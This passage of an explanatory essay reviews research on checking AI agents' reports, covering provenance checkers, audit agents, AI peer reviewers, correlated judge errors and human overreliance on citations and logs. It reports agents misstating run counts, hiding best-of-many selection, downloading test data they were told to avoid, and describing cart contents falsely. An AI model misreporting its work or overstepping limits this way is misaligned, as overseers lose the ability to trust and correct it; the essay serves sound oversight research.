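5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report. For 6.0%, the decoys run from 5.0% to 7.0% in steps of 0.2, leaving out 6.0% itself.
6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every decoy.

Suppose the sentence about refrigerated transport contributes 12 words and an entry in the results file has 4. If they share 3 words, there are 13 different words in total and the score is $3/\sqrt{13 \times 12}$, or 0.24, which is high enough. If they share only the word "growth", the score is $1/\sqrt{15 \times 12}$, or 0.07, which is too low for the checker to certify the match.

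One of the agents' papers reported the value 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11. The checker didn't certify the number, and a human reviewer labeled it as coming from the wrong source.

The decoys catch a different problem, which is wording that could fit more than one value. If the results file has growth rates for refrigerated transport over several periods, a decoy of 5.8% from another period may score as high as the real value. The wording then doesn't show which period the sentence means, so the checker doesn't certify the figure.

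The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and people could trace 78 of those 85 to the right source (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels. On papers held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Most of the checker's precision came from the context score. The decoy test added no precision on these samples, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented numbers.

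### "Not certified" doesn't mean "false"

This precision comes with low coverage. After correcting for the way they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of all results. People could trace most of the numbers it didn't certify, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other.

The researchers examined 37 sound numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In 6 cases, decoys matched as well as the right entry, and in 18, another entry scored higher. None of these problems is evidence of whether the number is correct.

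If the 40 computed figures in the market report were like the numbers in these papers, the checker would certify about 9 and leave 31 uncertified. Between 18 and 22 of those 31 would be sound, so a firm that deleted all 31 would lose more good figures than bad ones. It makes more sense to send them to a reviewer, along with the closest matches the checker found.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 bad ones, while the checker accepted 7. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. A firm could therefore give those numbers a lighter review, though 52 is a small sample.

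The checker certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra (based on only four papers) and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. It certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, even though the AI judge rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with the rest, but they haven't confirmed it. If they are right, a partner who checks the five figures in the executive summary learns little about the other 35.

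The study covers one benchmark, and both people who labelled the numbers belong to the research team. The checker would also need changes before a consultancy could use it. It reads LaTeX, the format of scientific papers, rather than Word or PowerPoint. It also skips whole numbers without a percent sign, so it would not check a market size of €460 million.

The researchers think agents could avoid most misattribution by inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent typing errors, but an agent could still insert the warehousing rate into a sentence about refrigerated transport. Some agents in the benchmark already inserted computed values automatically.

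### Giving the record to an AI auditor

The checker only handles numbers. Many findings in a report are stated in words, such as "the result holds after excluding the largest supplier", and someone or something has to read the record to check them.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a record designed for this purpose. A director agent assigns tasks to other agents, and after each task the system saves a checkpoint containing the conversations, intermediate results, draft report, settings and a human-readable summary. A version-control program separately saves the code, data and charts, labelled by task. An audit agent, a language model with access to all this material, can then answer questions about the work.

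Queen and colleagues first tested whether an AI auditor could find false claims. They took 50 claims from a report that their system had written about classifying stars, and altered 25 of them. In each altered claim, they changed a number or a sample size, removed a caveat, or described a validation that never happened. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

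They scored the auditor by F1, which combines two rates. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged claims that were really altered, and recall $R$ is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else, and it is low if the auditor misses most altered claims or if most of its flags are wrong. The auditor scored 0.965 with the structured record and 0.268 with the report alone.

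An auditor without evidence has good reason to answer "uncertain", but only "misrepresented" counts as a detection. This may explain why the auditor scored 0.268, when flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667. If every claim it flagged was really altered, its score means it flagged only about 4 of the 25 altered claims.

The structure of the record mattered as well. Auditors did worse on reports by two other systems, even though they had those systems' files. In one case the altered report gave the confusion rate between two types of star as 34% instead of 43%, and only 5 of 9 auditors noticed, because the correct value was buried in a notebook's output. The three systems wrote different reports, so the alterations differed too, but auditors still did best on reports by the researchers' own system after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

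The score of 0.965 measures how well an auditor finds claims that contradict the record. It doesn't measure errors in the work itself. In a genetics study with the same system, the agent treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters, which put every gene starting with "CD" into one family. A report that described this method accurately would match the record and still be wrong. A later audit found the mistake, but only because it checked whether the method was sound. An agent could make the same error in a market report by treating companies with similar names as one group.

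The test also had far more false claims than most drafts, at half the total. If precision and recall were both 96.5%, the auditor wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true claims. At the same rates, in a report with 2 false claims among 50, a reviewer would have only about four flagged claims to check, but nearly half of them would be false alarms.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

The second experiment tested whether the audit agent helps people review a paper. Queen and colleagues generated a paper from an unfinished run on protein mutations and used language models to suggest 75 errors to plant in it. They removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could have found in the time available, which left 36. They randomly divided eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four and gave each person an hour to review the paper.

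One group had the paper and the code. The other group also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| Per reviewer, on average | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found (of 36) | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The abstract describes this as finding 14 times as many valid errors. The ratio is correct, but an average of 0.25 among four people means that one person found one error. If a second person in that group had found one, the ratio would have been 7. With so few people, the experiment suggests that the audit agent helps but can't show by how much.

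The group with the better record also had an AI assistant, while the people with only the paper and code weren't allowed to use any AI tools. Giving both groups the same assistant, and only one of them the checkpoints, would show what the record adds. Queen and colleagues also built the system they were testing. They reduced one source of bias by having a language model match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. The model wasn't given the reviewers' group assignments.

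Even with the audit agent, reviewers found only about 10% of the planted errors in the hour they had. Of the 33 problems they reported, 19 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real flaws in the paper, and others false alarms. In one session, the audit agent withdrew its claim of a numerical error after the reviewer pointed to a chart that contradicted it. So reviewers also have to check the audit agent's findings, as they would a junior colleague's.

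### Why stored actions are better evidence than explanations

A reviewer can also ask the agent why it left a company out of the market total. The agent will give a plausible answer, but the model generates that answer the same way as any other text. The log entry for the command that removed the company comes from the software that ran the command.

An agent's report often differs from its record of the work. In *Into the Unknown*, an AI judge compared the agents' descriptions of their methods with their code and marked 52% of the criteria it applied as failed. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Nobody could spot such errors from the paper alone, because the descriptions are so close to what happened.

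Omissions can matter more. According to the literature review by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Owen (2026) studied agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in their reports only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. After Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task, little of the claimed improvement remained. The same review cites Eulig (2026), who argues that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict.

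Owen's transcripts contained information that the reports left out, so an agent's written reasoning is worth reading for leads. If the reviewer finds a mention of picking the best of many runs, they know what to look for, but they still have to count the runs in the log when there is no such mention.

Queen and colleagues had a similar experience with their own system, which they had told to avoid the test data in the protein task. An audit of the record showed that it had downloaded some anyway, and in which round. They went back to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued. Without the checkpoints, they would probably have had to start again.

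A log of the agent's actions is good evidence only if the agent can't change it. Wang and colleagues found that protection against tampering was reported for few of the systems they surveyed. The software that runs the agent should write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to edit or delete it. Reviewers and audit agents should get a read-only copy.

### What records cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost for a consultancy, because the tables and saved web pages behind a market report should take up far less space than the files from scientific simulations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied agents running such simulations and couldn't run their checker on 16 of the 135 submissions because the files exceeded 10 gigabytes. Another 15 took too long, mostly because of very large result files.

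Client confidentiality is a harder problem because the work record contains everything the agent read, which may include the client's sales data, interview notes and documents under a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who can open the record to check one growth rate may be able to see all of it, and the record may be kept longer than the firm is allowed to keep the data. According to *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a tool for storing research sessions, the design by Yin and colleagues lets a firm remove a step's contents but keep the entry showing that the step took place.

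Removing contents from the record also removes the inputs needed to rerun a calculation. A hash helps a little, because if the client still has the original file, the firm can recalculate the hash and confirm that the agent used that exact version. Wang and colleagues list privacy-preserving auditing among the unsolved problems, so for now firms need ordinary measures such as separate access rights for each project and a fixed deletion date.

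The last drawback is that the record takes time to read. Yin and colleagues give an example of a single six-hour run with more than 800 logged events, and Queen and colleagues describe millions of lines of logs and code in a long project. A longer log doesn't necessarily help people review better. A reviewer checking the 6.0% needs to open two scripts and three tables if the sentence links to the right row. Without that link, the reviewer has to search the whole log for the calculation, and may well skip the check with two days until delivery.

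## Automated checks before a person reviews

With two days until delivery, software should run as many checks as it can before a reviewer opens the market report. Quick checks with definite answers come first, so that software doesn't run slower, less reliable ones on claims with a dead link or a misquoted source.

| Check | Input | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source open? | A web address | Live, dead, probably invented or unknown | A working page that doesn't support the claim |
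| Does the quotation match? | A quote and the saved source | Found or not found | A genuine quote that covers half the claim |
| Do the numbers add up? | Figures that should fit together | Consistent or inconsistent | A wrong figure used consistently |
| Does a second model find support? | A claim and the cited passage | Full, partial or no support, or a contradiction | A claim that slightly overstates the source |
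| Does an AI reviewer find faults? | The whole draft | A list of comments | Something the draft should contain but doesn't |

### Links, quotations and sums

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a link checker that automates the test from their study in 83 lines of Python. When three models used it to correct their own citations, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. However, the same results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which seems to conflict with the figure of under 1%. A smaller model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

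The tool returned "unknown" for 10% to 20% of links, typically because of a paywall, a timeout or a site that blocks software. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, and 89% were live or merely blocked. So "unknown" is weak evidence of an invented source, and someone should open the link.

An agent can also fix a dead link by citing any page that loads, so a replacement citation has to go through all the checks again.

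Software checks a quotation by searching the saved source for its words, ignoring differences in capitals and symbols. Zhang and colleagues also accept a quote with an ellipsis in the middle. This is reasonable, but the omitted words could be a qualifier such as "excluding road freight", so the next check should use the full passage. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), matching also settled 94.1% of the fields in reference entries without a language model.

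A program can check a report's arithmetic without the sources. It tests whether growth rates follow from the start and end values, whether market shares add up to 100%, and whether the summary and the body give the same figure. If a table lists four market shares of 41%, 33%, 19% and 11%, they total 104%, and rounding to whole numbers can explain at most 2 of the 4 extra points. This check complements one that compares figures with the agent's files, because an agent that mistakenly used warehousing revenue throughout would pass every arithmetic test.

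### A second model as judge

How well a model judges whether a source supports a claim depends on the material. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the majority of three human annotators on five kinds of citation label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.88. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that another annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

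Both results look better than those from PwC's deliberately difficult test. Model judges do worse when whether a source supports a claim is a matter of interpretation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that model judges' assessments matched a pattern the models shared rather than the human annotators' assessments. Checking a claim such as "the new regulation favours small operators" is probably closer to this task than to checking a freight statistic.

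### One hundred errors in psychology papers

An AI reviewer reads the whole draft and comments on anything that looks wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made harder ones. The share of errors the models caught therefore partly reflects how hard the errors were.

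GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged their absence. In the market report, the equivalent might be a missing note that the market total excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

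Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which makes the 93 hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some of the comments that matched no planted error presumably describe real faults in the original papers, but nobody has checked. A language model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors.

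GPT-5.5 cost $0.30 per paper, while Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost about $50. Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it found the most errors that no other system in the test caught.

### Two other tests of AI reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms in a second benchmark from November 2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and also ran the AI reviewers on clean copies. They compared their own system, Skepthical, which fetches cited papers and runs code, with 11 others.

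Skepthical caught 71% of the astrophysics errors, the highest rate in that field. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81% and Skepthical caught 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%.

Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch. Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had access to the cited papers but never fetched one. In machine learning, some models caught almost 60% of the citation errors without opening any sources, probably because their training had covered the literature. Their training is unlikely to have covered the literature on refrigerated transport as thoroughly, so a firm should require the AI reviewer to fetch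 each source.

On clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. Among flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates exclude ambiguous flags, and the AI judges' verdicts often conflicted. The judges were more reliable at deciding whether a reviewer had caught a planted error. For one paper, a person agreed with 127 of 132 such decisions. In the other five, the judges had credited a catch that the person rejected.

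*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker that used GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers and a second GPT-5 call to remove false alarms. People confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, a precision of 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

Its precision is lower than Zubeldia and colleagues' false-alarm rates would suggest, but the measures differ, because a flag counted as correct only if the paper's own authors confirmed it as a real mistake.

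Bianchi and colleagues' checker found at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers, so a firm that released only drafts without flags would release almost nothing. The checker also marked as potentially substantive only 62 of the 86 confirmed mistakes that people put in that category. A reviewer who read only the mistakes marked that way would have missed the other 24.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports similar results for errors planted in eight subject areas. The best configuration found 71.6% of them, according to Litvak. Together, these tests suggest that even a good AI reviewer misses between a fifth and two fifths of planted errors.

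### Why nine judges are worth about two votes

One remedy is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of short texts. Each model had to decide whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to judging whether a cited source supports a claim. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

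If the nine judges had made independent mistakes, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

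$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if they always make the same mistakes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 votes.

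Using judges from different vendors barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Ambiguous items explain a little of the problem, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

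More accurate models still make many of the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised the total to 3.8, because the weaker models make different mistakes. But the weaker models also make more mistakes, and on that dataset the majority vote of all 11 models was slightly less accurate than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, the larger group was more accurate.

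### Why pooling still helps

In Litvak's test, pooling raised the catch rate from 71 to 93. This seems to contradict Kohli because a vote and a pool use the judges' answers differently. A mistake survives a vote if most judges share it, while a pool catches an error if even one judge does.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. The chance that both miss an error is

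$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times (0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.174,$$

so together they catch about 83%. Independent reviewers would catch 91%. The correlation reduces the gain but leaves a good part of it. False alarms also accumulate, though. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, with the same correlation, the two together flag about 15%. Litvak's total of 93 includes this benefit of pooling without its cost.

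Shared blind spots appear in Litvak's results too. All 11 systems on the leaderboard missed the same seven errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, and all errors had been equally hard, the expected number missed by every system would have been about 0.015.

A second reviewer adds most when it works differently from the first. Litvak ran the same models three times and found nothing new. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical, which read the cited papers, with Claude Code, which wrote its own scripts to test the numbers. They found almost no correlation (about 0.04) between the citation and numerical errors that the two tools caught.

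### Which claims a person should see

Failing a link or quotation check is enough to stop a claim, but passing one is never enough to release it. This leads to the following rules:

| Result | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Dead or invented link, or quote not found | Back to the agent, then through every check again, and to a person if it fails twice |
| Source blocked or behind a paywall | To a person |
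| Figures don't add up | To a person, with the calculation |
| Partial support, no support or a contradiction | To a person, with the passage |
| Two judges disagree | To a person |
| No check ran | To a person |
| Every check passed and the judges agree on full support | Released, subject to sampling |

The "no check ran" row is easy to forget. Zubeldia and colleagues traced Skepthical's catches to its components and found that its citation and numerical checkers failed mostly because the system had never selected the claim for checking. So the software has to list every claim in the draft before checking them, and it must not count a claim without a result as a pass.

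Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. Kohli's panel of nine was right on 91% of the items where all the judges agreed and 63% of the others. An AI reviewer's comments on the whole draft also go to a person. Duplicates are merged first, and complaints about mathematics are held back until code has tested them.

The earlier example assumed that 14 of the 60 cited claims lack support. If the judge flags 12 of those 14 and also 5 of the 46 sound ones (these rates are invented), a reviewer has 17 claims to check. At ten minutes each, that takes just under three hours, instead of ten hours for all 60. Of the 43 claims released without review, 2 are unsupported.

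The reviewer will find the 5 false alarms but not the 2 misses, because nobody looks at released claims. Requiring more judges to agree wouldn't remove the problem, since even Kohli's unanimous panel was wrong 9% of the time. The firm therefore also has to send some released claims to a person. Checking them may well find nothing in a single report, but over many reports it shows how often the judge passes a bad claim.

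The firm can also test its rules before using them. Hossain and colleagues used 100 examples labelled by people to choose between a plain majority and more elaborate voting rules. Plain majority won on all eight factuality datasets, so a firm probably doesn't need the elaborate ones.

### Can these tools replace human checking?

The first argument for replacing human review with automated checks is that agents can produce more work than people can review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work on topics in optimization and physical science, and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review. They estimate that a full review would take months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

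AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, cost less than $1 per paper. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses. Human reviewers don't set a high standard, since few of them found any of the 36 errors planted in a machine-learning paper.

This evidence is limited. The survey measured what people thought of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews caught, and the organisers conclude only that the system can assist human reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira checked only part of their agents' work and found no major scientific error in that part.

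The case against replacing human reviewers with AI rests on planted errors that single AI reviewers miss, mistakes that AI judges share, and omissions that no system caught. Litvak also raises the possibility that AI reviewers are bad at finding the errors that matter most in real drafts, and has no data to rule it out. None of these three tests gave human reviewers the same planted errors, so we can't tell from them whether replacing people would let more or fewer errors through.

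I think automated checks can already replace a person for links, quotations and sums, because a person would only repeat the same operation more slowly. For checking whether sources support the claims that cite them, and for finding faults in the whole document, the tools are good enough to prioritize what a person reads. Reviewers should spend some of the time saved looking for omissions. An AI auditor with access to the work record can list what the agent excluded, but someone who knows the client has to decide which exclusions the report should mention.

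## What citations and action logs do to a reviewer's judgement

The reviewer of the market report now has 17 flagged citations to check, each with a passage from its source, and can open the agent's log for the rest. Checking takes less work because the reviewer doesn't have to hunt for the source, which should reduce the number of errors that get through. But the citations and log also make the draft look as if someone has already checked it, so the reviewer may see less need to, which should let more errors through. Several experiments give some idea of which effect is stronger, although none of the participants was reviewing a report for a client.

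### Citations and stated trust

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. Three of the eight researchers work at Deloitte. Each answer was up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a Google search had returned for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

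Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but 0.27 less if they were random, so random citations still scored 0.12 points above none. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the paper includes no direct test of that 0.12-point difference.

The 0.27 penalty is also odd, because most people with random citations had no way of knowing that the links were irrelevant. Participants saw only a reference number until they moved the mouse over it to display the web address, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Part of the penalty probably comes from chance differences between the groups. The analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are.

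People who checked citations gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing an irrelevant link could also lower trust, and the data fit both explanations. Participants trusted answers with random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). Yet people who had seen an irrelevant link didn't trust the chatbot's next answers any less. A reviewer who finds one bad citation in a market report should check the others more carefully.

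### What people accept when the sources are a click away

The trust ratings had no consequences for the participants. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people accept wrong answers. In their preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly without help.

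For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta. They didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to real and mostly accurate sources, or with both. Every participant saw each combination once.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers (%) | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
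| Agreed with wrong answers (%) | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Difference (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Only with sources did people agree with correct answers more often than with wrong ones. (The negative differences come from the choice of questions, whose wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.)

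These results show both effects of evidence. Adding sources to a wrong answer raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but agreement with the answer fell by ten points.

But 68% still accepted the wrong answer, mainly because most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer only 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, and 24% if they had sources but didn't click. Each link led to a whole web page, and participants had to find the relevant sentence themselves.

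In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. They clicked on sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the experiment. Being watched by a researcher probably explains some of the difference.

People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Only three of the twelve explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by accident, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, an agent that corrects contradictions in its own draft could remove one of the few warning signs that readers notice. The software that compares figures within the report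 should therefore list contradictions before the agent corrects them.

Whether to show the agent's explanation next to the source depends on which mistakes matter. If an agent were right 90% of the time and people behaved as in this experiment, they would reach the right answer 74% of the time with both the explanation and the source, and 69% with the source alone. But sources alone are probably better for a reviewer, because accepting a wrong claim sends an error to the client, while doubting a sound one wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

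### Three studies of an agent's log

A log contains much more than a few links. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

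In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

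The same problem occurred on a smaller scale when the task was ordering a pizza. The agent wrote that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two. The log included both the agent's description and a picture of what had happened, and the participant believed the description.

Nobody did the tasks without a log, so this study can't show whether the log helped or hurt. In the second study, participants could still open the full log, but for each task they also saw one of three shorter displays, which the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation display gave the answer with a short justification, linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

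| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the flowchart and the specification would run from about −2 to +54 points. Each display also came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People took longest with the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. That extra time and checking may account for some of the specification's advantage.

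Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But looking up the youth price is a reasonable step whether the agent finds the price or guesses it, and a flowchart doesn't show which happened. Several participants praised the list of assumptions. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one said that only the specification showed this.

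For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full log, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

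This small gain of two correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected with the old interface and accepted with the new one. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors.

People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one. They were also more confident than people who caught an error using the new interface (4.23). A firm therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review was good. The researchers suspect that green ticks next to the requirements may be partly responsible, because the interface showed a tick whenever the agent's log listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

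Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

The third study's results are also uncertain, since the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero and the one for false confidence only just excludes it. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a newer model would probably make fewer and different errors. All three studies tested the same agent with people who work in technology. Someone who knows the freight industry might spot an implausible figure without opening the log.

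Other work with agents also gives mixed results. According to the literature review by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) found that involving users in an agent's planning doesn't lead to appropriate trust. However, reviewers with an audit agent found more planted errors than those with only a paper and its code. Several of the Microsoft participants wanted to query the log in a similar way.

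### Verification cost

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check one claim. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In simplified form, a reviewer checks a claim if

$$p \times L > c,$$

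where $p$ is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the claim is wrong, $L$ is the cost of letting an error through, and $c$ is the verification cost. (The formula is a simplification of their argument, and it assumes that a check always finds the error.)

Suppose a reviewer thinks that 20% of an agent's claims are wrong and that a missed error causes an hour of trouble later. Checking a claim is then worth up to 12 minutes, so the reviewer makes a ten-minute check. If the agent adds a link to a 200-page PDF, the claim looks more reliable. The reviewer lowers the estimated chance of error to 10%, which makes a check worth only 6 minutes. Finding the right page still takes 9 minutes, so the reviewer skips the check. If the agent had shown the exact passage instead, the check might take one minute, and the reviewer would make it even at 10%.

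Evidence reduces the effort of checking on one side of the inequality and the reviewer's suspicion on the other. It encourages checking if it reduces the effort by a larger factor than the suspicion, which a bare link may well not do.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with mazes. In the first of five experiments, 340 people decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the hardest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

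In the later experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. A wrong citation is usually harder to spot than a route drawn through a wall, so highlighting a passage may help less than highlighting the route did. But the pattern fits the results on sources, where most people didn't bother to search three web pages for one fact.

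*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from other researchers' experiments. It lists 29 results on people who made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

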